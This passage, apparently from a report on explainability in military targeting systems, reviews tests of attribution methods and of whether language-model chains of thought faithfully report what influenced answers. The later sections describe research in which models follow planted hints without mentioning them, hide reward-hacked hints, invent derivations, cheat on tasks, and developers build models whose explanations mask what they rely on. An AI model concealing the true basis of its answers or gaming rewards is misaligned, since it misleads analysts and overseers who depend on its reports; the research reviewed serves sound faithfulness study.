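The table omits Grad-CAM because the score is calculated from three facts, not from an image. If a convolutional network detected the convoy in the drone footage, Grad-CAM could explain that earlier step separately. All the numbers in the table are calculated on the assumption that the detection was correct.

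Suppose the operator's screen reads "Main reason: heat signature", based on Shapley values. She checks the thermal footage and finds that the heat came from a fire behind the vehicle. She might think the main reason for nominating the vehicle is gone, but it still scores 0.6 and stays on the list. If the screen had read "Main reason: near depot", based on a counterfactual, she would have checked the depot, learned that it closed a year ago, and rightly expected the vehicle to drop off the list.

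The counterfactual is more useful here for an operator with time to check one fact, because it identifies the facts on which the nomination depends. Shapley values of the score would be more useful for an engineer who wants to know why some listed vehicles rank above others, because that explanation has to include heat. It would be more precise to replace "main reason" on the screen with a complete statement, such as "Largest share of the score, compared with a vehicle that has none of these features: heat signature" or "Would not be on the list if outside the convoy".

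## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

For the invented vehicle, Shapley values and gradients gave different main reasons, and each was correct for the question it answers. Anyone can check this by hand, because the model is one line long. But an image classifier may have millions of parameters and no readable formula to compare an explanation with. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that if people knew what was important to a model, they would not need to estimate it. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, by changing the input, the training data or the model itself and checking whether the explanation fits what happens.

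### Deleting features in order of importance

The deletion test removes features one by one, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and runs the model after each removal. If the ranking is faithful, the model's score should fall sharply early on. *RISE* (2018), which introduced the heat-map method used on the whaling boat, measures this fall as the area under the curve of scores, so a smaller area is better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) gives an example in which a photograph of an albatross has an area of 0.27, meaning that roughly 27 per cent of the pixels had to be removed before the classifier stopped recognising the bird entirely.

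Removing heat lowers the vehicle's score from 1.0 to 0.6. Then removing the depot lowers it to 0, and it stays at 0 when the convoy is also removed. Each step adds the average of the scores before and after it to the area, so the area is 0.8 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.1.

| Order | Method that ranks this way | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
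| heat, depot, convoy | Shapley values; LIME with equal weights | 1.0, 0.6, 0, 0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| depot, convoy, heat | gradients; removing one feature | 1.0, 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| depot, heat, convoy | neither group | 1.0, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Neither group of methods scores best on the deletion test. Depot and convoy affect the score only when both are present, so once the depot is gone, removing the convoy changes nothing, and removing heat lowers the score fastest. A ranking cannot show this dependence because it gives each feature a fixed place regardless of which features have already been removed. Depot and convoy also have identical roles in the model. A method that gives them equal values, as Shapley values must, will rank heat above both or below both, but not between them.

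The last column comes from the insertion test, which starts from the baseline and adds features, most important first. Heat should come first here because it is the only feature that raises the score by itself. The order that did best on the deletion test does worst on this one.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area. For the vehicle, this gives 0.2 for the order that starts with heat and −0.2 for the gradient order. The paper also measures the smallest deletion that changes the classification, and the gradient order does better on this measure. Deleting the depot alone takes the vehicle off the list, while starting with heat requires deleting two features. An engineer can therefore determine which order scores better by choosing the measure. The paper also optimises its rankings directly for the two areas, so a good result on those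 areas is not independent evidence that its explanations are faithful.

The result also depends on what replaces a deleted feature. If the background vehicles all come from the depot's own car park, "deleting" the depot changes nothing, because they are all near the depot too. Deleting the features in the order depot, heat, convoy then gives an area of 2.1, the worst of the six possible orders.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in real networks. They compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, changing only what replaced the deleted pixels, such as noise, a single colour or shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They also proved that the ranking can change in a linear model. If the test replaces pixels with zeros, the best-scoring methods include RISE and Integrated Gradients,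 which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. If the test adds random noise to the pixels instead, the best-scoring methods are plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

Insertion gave steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that 80 per cent of its score came from images very unlike the training images. None of the existing fillers they tried both removed the information and kept the pictures realistic. A low deletion area may therefore mean that the ranking identifies the pixels the network uses, or those whose replacement most disrupts the network's output. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), Poppi and colleagues built a deliberately wrong heat map, Fake-CAM, which outscored leading methods on existing faithfulness metrics of this kind.

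### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues tried to separate errors caused by lost information from errors caused by showing a network images unlike those it was trained on. Their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest from every training and test image, then trains new networks from scratch on the altered training images. If accuracy still falls sharply, the deleted pixels probably carried information needed for accurate predictions.

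A test with random deletions shows why they thought retraining was necessary. A network trained on intact photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, was 76.68 per cent accurate. When they replaced 90 per cent of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the fall therefore came from showing the network images unlike those it was trained on.

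They then tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three sets of photographs, training five networks for each method and level of damage. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages many noisy estimates, did worse than a single estimate, so averaging alone does not explain the improvement.

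Besides taking computing time, retraining means that the test no longer examines the original model. Suppose convoys in the training data nearly always form near depots. A new model trained without the depot feature can use convoys in its place and lose no accuracy, even if the old model relied heavily on the depot. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may hold up until the last of several redundant features is removed. They recommend testing at several levels of deletion so that a sudden fall in accuracy can reveal redundant features.

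The same difference appears in radar images. Belloni and colleagues' network lost most of its accuracy when they removed the ground around the vehicles after training. Shaya removed most of the surroundings for both training and testing, and the networks reached 98.5 per cent accuracy. The vehicle alone therefore contains enough information for almost perfect recognition on MSTAR.

A heat map can also get a good ROAR result because of its shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; workshop version 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred finished maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another simple filter, which thickens the marked areas, improved it in 74. ROAD, a later variant of the test, had the same weakness.

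This appears to be because deleting one solid patch destroys more of a picture than deleting scattered dots. Networks retrained on bird photographs with half the pixels deleted at random were 71 per cent accurate. When the deleted half was a single random rectangle, they were 28 per cent accurate. Neither deletion used any information about the model, so a heat map with smooth blobs can score better than a speckled one without being more faithful.

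### Randomising the model

A heat map can also look right without depending on the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of heat map with the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without training or a model. Some of the heat maps looked strikingly similar to that output. An analyst who saw a lorry outlined might conclude that the network had based its output on the lorry, when the explanation tool had only traced the lorry's edges.

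Their test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. After each layer, the researchers compare the new heat map with the original. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so an explanation of what it learned ought to change. The maps from gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with Grad-CAM, stayed the same however much of the network was randomized.

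In a second version, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed again. Guided Backpropagation still marked plausible parts of a handwritten digit, although the network trained on shuffled labels had learned nothing useful about digits.

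Looking at the maps was a poor way to judge whether they matched the model. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But the correlation between the pixel rankings before and after randomisation, with positive and negative importance counted separately, fell to zero almost at once.

A method that fails the test is useless for finding faults in a model, because it would give much the same explanation if the model were broken. Passing is much less informative. Suppose an engineer changes the vehicle's formula to 0.2 × (near depot AND in convoy) + 0.7 × heat signature. The gradients change to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7, and the Shapley values to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Both methods pass, although they ranked the original model's features differently.

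A change in a map after randomisation also doesn't always show that the map depended on what the network had learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. The result also depends on how the engineer draws the random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) nevertheless adapts the tests to models that locate objects as well as name them, which is the type used to draw boxes on drone video. Randomisation takes little effort and works well enough for discarding bad methods before anyone relies on them.

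### Planting a known shortcut

The tests so far lack a correct answer to compare the explanation with. An engineer can create one by planting a shortcut. She might add a small bright square to the corner of every training image of one type of vehicle, and to no other images. After training, she adds the square to pictures of other vehicles. If the model now labels them as the first type, it has learned the shortcut, and she can check whether the explanation marks the corner. Without checking the labels, she couldn't tell whether an unmarked corner meant that the explanation had failed or that the model had ignored the square.

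Hooker and colleagues used artificial data for a similar purpose. They generated examples with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the informative features last. When they deleted features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking had been good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until 75 per cent of the features had been deleted and only the informative ones remained. Deletion without retraining had therefore failed to reveal that the ranking was bad.

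*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) applies the idea to SHAP. It constructs small models in which the relevant features are known exactly and finds cases where SHAP scores are misleading about which features matter. These cases prove that such errors are possible, but they don't show how often the errors occur in models trained on real data.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, came closer to ordinary use. They directly measured which features affected a network's output, rather than planting shortcuts. For each of eight standard datasets, they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. They made 20 copies of each example with one feature moved up or down by as much as 10 per cent of its range. A feature counted as influential if these changes had a larger effect on the output than four-fifths of comparable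 changes.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying such features. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The image result is less of a problem for an analyst looking at a drone picture, because Bilodeau and colleagues treated single pixels as features and sampled ten of them. An analyst can see that a heat map has coloured the earth wall even if the map is wrong about one pixel.

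Even if an explanation method reveals a planted square, it may not help an analyst find an accidental shortcut. The square is small, always in the same place and easy to recognise, and the engineer knows where to look. An accidental shortcut may be a texture spread over the whole picture, and an analyst who has not thought of it could see it highlighted and not recognise it as a fault.

### When methods disagree

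If no test shows which method is right, an engineer might run several and trust the results they share. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. They objected when the top features, their order or their signs did not match, but generally did not mind different numbers, since LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are different quantities.

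Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. The simplest is the share of features that two explanations have in common among their top k:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

For the vehicle, with k = 1, Shapley values list heat, while gradients list the depot or the convoy, so the agreement is 0. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts only features that have the same position in both lists.

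They applied such measures to six methods on four datasets, including COMPAS, which contains seven facts about each of several thousand American defendants. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank high what the other ranked low. On news texts, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same positions. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which worked with patches of pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked with single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

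The researchers showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they resolved such conflicts. In 86 per cent of the answers, people either described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or said they did not know. If an engineer has set up a targeting system to show the results of only one method, the operator will not see that another method would have produced a different explanation.

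*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) regards much of this disagreement as unsurprising. It argues that a conflict is informative only if the methods explain the same output with the same baseline and the same treatment of missing features. Under its checklist, engineers confirm these points and measure each method's approximation error before they report a real disagreement. By this standard, the methods applied to the vehicle do not disagree, since they calculate different quantities. That distinction doesn't help an operator whose screen reads only "Main reason".

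*GRANITE* (2026) traces conflicts between explanations to interactions between features and to features that tend to occur together, and looks for groups of cases in which the explanations agree. Vehicles in convoys form such a group. For them, the formula reduces to 0.6 × near depot + 0.4 × heat signature. If the baseline is also in a convoy, gradients and Shapley values both give 0.6 for the depot and 0.4 for heat. An explanation restricted to convoys would therefore be easier to interpret, provided the screen stated the restriction.

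Changing the model can change the explanation even when the explanation method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP attributions differ between models of different types that make the same predictions. If an army replaced its classifier, it could get different reasons for the same target nominations, and accuracy tests would not reveal the difference.

Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that they match the model. Shapley values and LIME with equal weights give the vehicle exactly the same numbers, but neither predicts the score without the depot. Developers can also build a model that produces innocuous explanations while relying on something else, and Krishna and colleagues cite earlier research on manipulation.

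### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some of these failures are unavoidable for attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear, in their sense, if it treats each feature separately whenever the model adds up separate effects of its features.

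The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary over a continuous range around the case, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the possible models must be flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way further off. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition, but a model known to be linear does not.

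To see how the two properties cause trouble, suppose a model uses only an engine's temperature, on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline is a cold engine at 0, and the vehicle's engine is at 0.8.

- Model A: score = 0.5 × temperature
- Model B: score = temperature up to 0.6, and 1.2 − temperature above that

Both models give a score of 0 for the cold engine and 0.4 for the vehicle, so by completeness the attribution for temperature must be 0.4 in both. But if the engine gets slightly hotter, model A's score rises and model B's falls. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell whether the score will rise or fall.

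Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart. For a user who relies only on the attribution, they prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of correctly concluding that the model lacks it. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. A user who ignored the model and flipped a coin would do just as well, with 0.5 for both.

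The guarantee fails in the worst case, and the experiments with eight datasets suggest that real training often doesn't produce models that are easier to read. Bilodeau and colleagues also averaged over a family of simple one-feature curves that the theorem doesn't cover. For between a quarter and a half of these curves, the attribution had the opposite sign from the slope.

The theorem does not mean that SHAP calculates Shapley values wrongly, or that no explanation can be faithful. Plain gradients are reliable for very small changes, although they may be wrong about larger ones. The theorem also does not apply to the original vehicle, whose features are only yes or no. Some later papers state the theorem too strongly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), for example, summarises it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

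Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. If an operator wants to know whether a man's rating would still be above the threshold without the data from one phone, the software can remove that data and recalculate the rating. The answer may still depend on what replaces the data, but the operator gets it from the model's output instead of inferring it from a list of importance values.

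Caraker and colleagues prove a different limit, which applies when two features carry nearly the same information. Two equally accurate models may then rely on different features of the pair, so no single ranking of the two can be faithful to each model and also stay the same after retraining. The ranking can stay the same only if the two features are tied, but then it lacks what Caraker and colleagues call completeness, a ranking of all the features. (Bilodeau and colleagues use the word for values that add up.) In their survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found that 68 per cent had unstable rankings when models were retrained. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models made reversals rare but produced ties.

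Each of the conflicting rankings may accurately describe its own model, so this instability is not evidence of unfaithfulness. It matters when someone treats the ranking as a fact about the world. For example, "changes phones often" might rank as the main reason for targeting a man before a model update and "changes address often" afterwards, although nothing about him has changed. The preprint comes from independent researchers, who checked their proofs by computer. This confirms the logic but does not show how closely real data fit the assumptions behind the numerical results.

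### Radar networks and the ground around the vehicle

Attribution has nevertheless exposed a real fault in target recognition. Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM maps and Li and colleagues used Shapley values, and both groups found evidence that radar networks relied on background clutter.

The finding is credible because experiments without explanation tools agree with it. Shaya reports that Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting clutter that was identical in training and test images. This was more than a decade before Grad-CAM existed. Zhou and colleagues later trained a network on clutter alone, and it correctly identified over 40 per cent of the vehicles from images that did not show them, against 10 per cent by chance. When Geng and colleagues swapped the clutter in the test images, accuracy fell to between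 50 and 60 per cent. Researchers already knew about the bias in the dataset, but attribution located and measured the problem inside particular networks.

Li and colleagues also looked for the cause. Vehicle types differed in how bright they were relative to the ground around them, and these differences were much the same in the training and test images, so a network could use relative brightness to help identify the type. When the researchers randomly adjusted the ground's brightness to remove this clue, clutter's Shapley share could fall. Large networks still relied on the ground's texture, which the adjustment had not changed.

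*Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) reports a larger effect. In six ordinary networks, clutter accounted for 24 to 44 per cent of the Shapley total. After training designed to make the networks ignore changes in clutter, its share was 5 to 9 per cent. This resembles a planted-shortcut test in reverse, in which researchers discourage the use of a known cue and the explanation changes accordingly. The result supports using Shapley values for large regions such as "vehicle" and "ground", but provides little evidence about their accuracy for single pixels.

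Sun and colleagues saw Grad-CAM highlight the background in radar images and blamed Grad-CAM, while Heiligers and Huizing blamed the network. A heat map alone cannot distinguish between these interpretations, but changing the background and running the network again can.

The radar work uses a public dataset, and several groups have reproduced the effect. It is separate from an often-repeated story, unsupported by any documented experiment, about an army's neural network that seemed to detect tanks but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

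Networks can also identify vehicles from the background in newer data. ATRNet-STAR covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, whereas MSTAR's vehicles stood in a single grass field. Shaya trained and tested networks on ATRNet-STAR images with the vehicles blanked out, and they were 63.3 per cent accurate, against 2.5 per cent by chance. To check whether the position of the blank square was the clue, he gave another network only that position, and it was 5.2 per cent accurate. The background clues did not carry over to new scenes. Networks trained on background alone were 75.6 per cent accurate in the scenes they had learned from and 6.9 per cent accurate in others.

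Shaya also compared SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, with a network first trained on ordinary photographs. Both were 99.1 per cent accurate on complete MSTAR images, so a buyer who compared only the usual accuracy figures would have seen no difference between them. With the vehicles blanked out, SARATR-X was 79.2 per cent accurate and the other network 73.3 per cent.

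## Explanations written by language models

Reading a heat map requires knowing what its colours measure, but anyone on a targeting staff can read an explanation that a language model writes in ordinary sentences. The model produces this explanation the way it produces any other text. It repeatedly calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, then adds one token. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that what the model writes about its own reasoning is true.

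Suppose an analyst gives a language model nine reports about a warehouse and asks whether it is a weapons store or a civilian business. Eight of the reports describe what someone saw or heard. The ninth is an unsupported comment from the previous shift that the building is a weapons store. The model answers "weapons store" and writes an explanation that mentions night guards and unmarked lorries but not the comment.

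### Three kinds of text on the screen

The analyst may have requested that paragraph after reading the answer. If so, the paragraph cannot have influenced the answer, because the model wrote it afterwards to fit the reports and the answer already on the screen. The paragraph might still describe correctly what produced the answer, but it can also be wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example in which researchers traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, which covered sums of "something near 36" and "something near 60". When someone asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That is a correct way to add, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the description.

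In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have inside information about themselves. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour and the other's. For each model, the other model's predictions were as accurate as its own. Earlier experiments disagree on this point, but if the result holds more widely, the analyst could get equally good reasons by giving the conversation to a different model.

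The paragraph might instead be a chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long ones. Every new token depends on the text before it, so a chain of thought can influence the answer. But that text also includes the prompt, so the comment from the previous shift can affect the answer without passing through the written reasoning.

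Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, turn this into three conditions. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they are:

- H(A | C) is low: someone who has read the reasoning is left with little uncertainty about the answer.
- I(P; A | C) ≈ 0: for that reader, the prompt adds almost no further information about the answer.
- A depends causally on C: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

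The paragraph about guards and lorries could meet the first condition and fail the second. If deleting the comment from the prompt changed the answer but not the reasoning, the comment had affected the answer in a way the reasoning did not show.

A language model can write a summary with links to source reports. A search program first picks passages from a collection of reports and copies them into the prompt. The model then writes the summary and puts a link after each sentence. The passages could have influenced the summary, since they were in the prompt. But the model generates the links as text too, so the report it links to a sentence may not be the one that led to that sentence. Some programs instead add links after the model has finished, by searching for reports that resemble each sentence. Those reports may never have been in the prompt.

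### Planting a hint

An engineer can test a heat map by planting a bright square in the training images. Researchers test written reasoning in a similar way, by planting a hint in the prompt:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to another answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moved to the cue.
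4. Count how many explanations in those cases mention the cue.

mention rate = moved answers whose explanation mentions the cue / all answers that moved to the cue

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and switches to the answer suggested by a cue on 40 of them. If 10 of those 40 explanations mention the cue, the mention rate is 10/40, or 25 per cent. The other 60 questions are excluded because the cue had no visible influence on the answers.

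Some answers may change by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and argues that a single run is not enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful. If 4 of the 40 answers would have changed without any cue, their explanations correctly left it out. Excluding those four, the rate would be 10/36, or 28 per cent. Asking each question several times, with and without the cue, would reduce the problem.

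The method comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Miles Turpin and colleagues, 2023). As Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin's team rearranged the answer options so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for whichever option the model had picked.

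In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they used six types of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced it. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints did so more often but mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

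Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions from a general test of 57 subjects and a set of graduate-level science problems. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. Jia and colleagues also used graduate-level science questions and had four other language models judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

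*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tested three small models before criticising the method. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but calculated its rate over all trials with a hint, whether or not the answer changed.

| Study | Models | Cases counted | Share that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
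| Chen and colleagues (Anthropic) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 | answers that moved | 25%, 39% |
| Young | 12 open-weight reasoning models | answers that moved | 69.7% overall, 39.7% to 89.9% by model |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | answers that moved | 89.4%, 54.3% |
| Zaman and Srivastava | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B | answers that moved | at most 20% |
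| Mehta | 11 models from several companies | all trials with a hint | 20.7% |

The rates range from 20 per cent or less to almost 90 per cent, and differences between models explain only part of that range. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in the Anthropic study and 74.8 per cent in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated between the two studies and that his criterion was broader.

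The measured rate of acknowledgement can depend heavily on the criterion used. Young mainly used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, which gave an overall rate of 69.7 per cent. A second procedure, which began with a keyword search, gave 82.6 per cent on the same texts. For hints about a professor's opinion, the language model's judgements gave 53.9 per cent and the second procedure gave 97.3. A chain of thought can mention the professor, include a promise to check the answer independently, and then reach the professor's answer by another argument. A keyword search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a reader would conclude that the professor's opinion had made no difference.

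How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They did so in 79.4 per cent of cases when told that the answer came from unauthorised access to an answer key, but in only 35.5 per cent when told that they had chosen the answer themselves in an earlier conversation. The comment on the warehouse is closer to an earlier answer or a professor's opinion than to a stolen answer key. If the same pattern held, an earlier assessment would be among the influences that models most often leave out of their written reasoning.

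What an analyst can learn also depends on which text they see. Young searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for keywords, and found a reference to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning and leave out many other things as well. Either way, an analyst who sees only the final answer misses most of the references to the hint.

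Developers often treat a chain of thought as an account of how a model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods and found that 21.7 per cent based a method or a safety argument on that assumption. The same was true of 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous systems.

### Does an omission make an explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A language model performs many calculations in parallel, and an explanation a few paragraphs long must leave most of them out. It could omit the hint and still describe other things that affected the answer.

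Researchers took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one. In those cases, the reasoning had influenced the answer even though it did not mention the hint. Further experiments suggested that a hint can act partly through reasoning that does not mention it, for example by changing which arguments the model writes down.

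They also ran each model many times on the same question and calculated the chance that at least one of k attempts would mention the hint:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts in which the answer changed, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 90 per cent with 16 attempts. More attempts hardly helped when the hints were hidden in formatting tags or marked by black squares.

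This supports the view that the model sometimes leaves out the professor for lack of space. But the measure rises quickly with the number of attempts, even when most explanations omit the hint. If each attempt had an independent 25 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 attempts would mention it 99 per cent of the time, whereas an analyst normally reads only one explanation.

An explanation can also mislead by omission. Every sentence about the guards and the lorries may be true, but the analyst will still think that the software called the warehouse a weapons store because of eight reports, when it may have repeated the previous shift's opinion. If she then treats its answer as independent confirmation of that opinion, she has counted the opinion twice. Barez and colleagues accept that an explanation need not include every internal calculation, but they require it to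 identify the causally important factors, which include a comment that can reverse the answer.

Language models sometimes invent steps in their explanations, as well as leaving things out. In one case, a prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4 and contained invented arithmetic. Measurements of its internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

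### Tests without planted hints

Some tests of models' explanations add a hint to the question, such as a Stanford professor's guess at the answer. Intelligence reports don't contain such hints, so the tests may create the fault they find. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) therefore used ordinary questions in pairs, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes answered "yes" to both, or "no" to both, with a coherent argument each time. The researchers have preliminary evidence that this happened because the models preferred one of the two answers, and none of the arguments mentioned that preference.

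The rate reached 13 per cent in one model on the market, but was 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also left out three-quarters of the hints in the Anthropic study. The two results are compatible because paired questions detect only contradictions. A model that followed the previous shift's comment every time would never contradict itself, so it would pass.

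Karvonen and colleagues looked for causes that nobody had planted. They collected real conversations and used one language model to find odd behaviour in another. The investigating model then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B misstated which numbers a short piece of code could return. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min". When the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts. Each investigation costs one or two dollars. The method also found some reasoning models whose behaviour a reader could not easily have predicted from the chain of thought.

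Written explanations can help predict a model's other answers, which is evidence in their favour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a second model was given a model's explanation of one answer and had to predict that model's answers to similar questions. Explanations from every model tested made these predictions more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and chains of thought helped too. The explanations therefore contain real information about how a model decides, but even those from the best models corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness varied with the model and the task, so results for one model or task may not hold for another. It concluded that such explanations cannot generally be trusted.

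Another argument for treating chains of thought as explanations is that if a model cannot solve a problem without writing out the steps, it must be using those steps to reach its answer. Barez and colleagues give this argument considerable weight, and cite an experiment in which chains of thought revealed that AI agents were cheating on complex tasks. But they reply that a model may use the text to reason in one case and only as decoration in the next. They also cite experiments in which models solved more problems after receiving meaningless filler such as rows of dots. Some of the benefit of a long chain of thought may therefore come from the additional computation, regardless of the text's content.

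For targeting, this would make the reasoning more trustworthy in some tasks than in others. A model probably needs many written steps to work out from hundreds of phone records whether three people met at one site, and an analyst could check each step. But the model could repeat the label in a colleague's comment without writing out any steps.

### Instructing and training models to report influences

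The easiest remedy is to tell the model to report any hints. When Mehta added this instruction, every response in the main experiment acknowledged the hint. But 68.2 per cent of responses also appeared to report a hint when the questions contained none. This figure is hard to interpret because the search terms included the word "hint", so a response that said "I found no hints" would have counted as reporting one.

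The other drawbacks do not depend on keywords. With the instruction, accuracy fell from 43.6 to 27.7 per cent, and the share of answers that followed the misleading hint rose from 29.5 to 53.2 per cent. Some of this could be due to chance differences between the questions, which Mehta did not match across conditions. But telling a model to look for influences may draw attention to them and make them stronger. *From Plausible to Actionable* also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse.

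Training takes more effort. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) ran a model with and without a cue. A second model, the simulator, read the chain of thought written with the cue and predicted what the answer would have been without it. If the prediction was wrong, the first model kept rewriting its reasoning to state the cue's influence until the simulator predicted correctly or ten attempts had failed. Training then made the model more likely to produce chains of thought that led to correct predictions and less likely to produce the others.

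They scored the result with a measure that penalises both missed influences and false reports of influence:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

If a model attributed every answer to the cue, the second share would be zero, and so would the score. Training raised the score by about 35 points, including on types of cue not in the training data. Models trained this way may still follow the professor, but they are more likely to disclose it.

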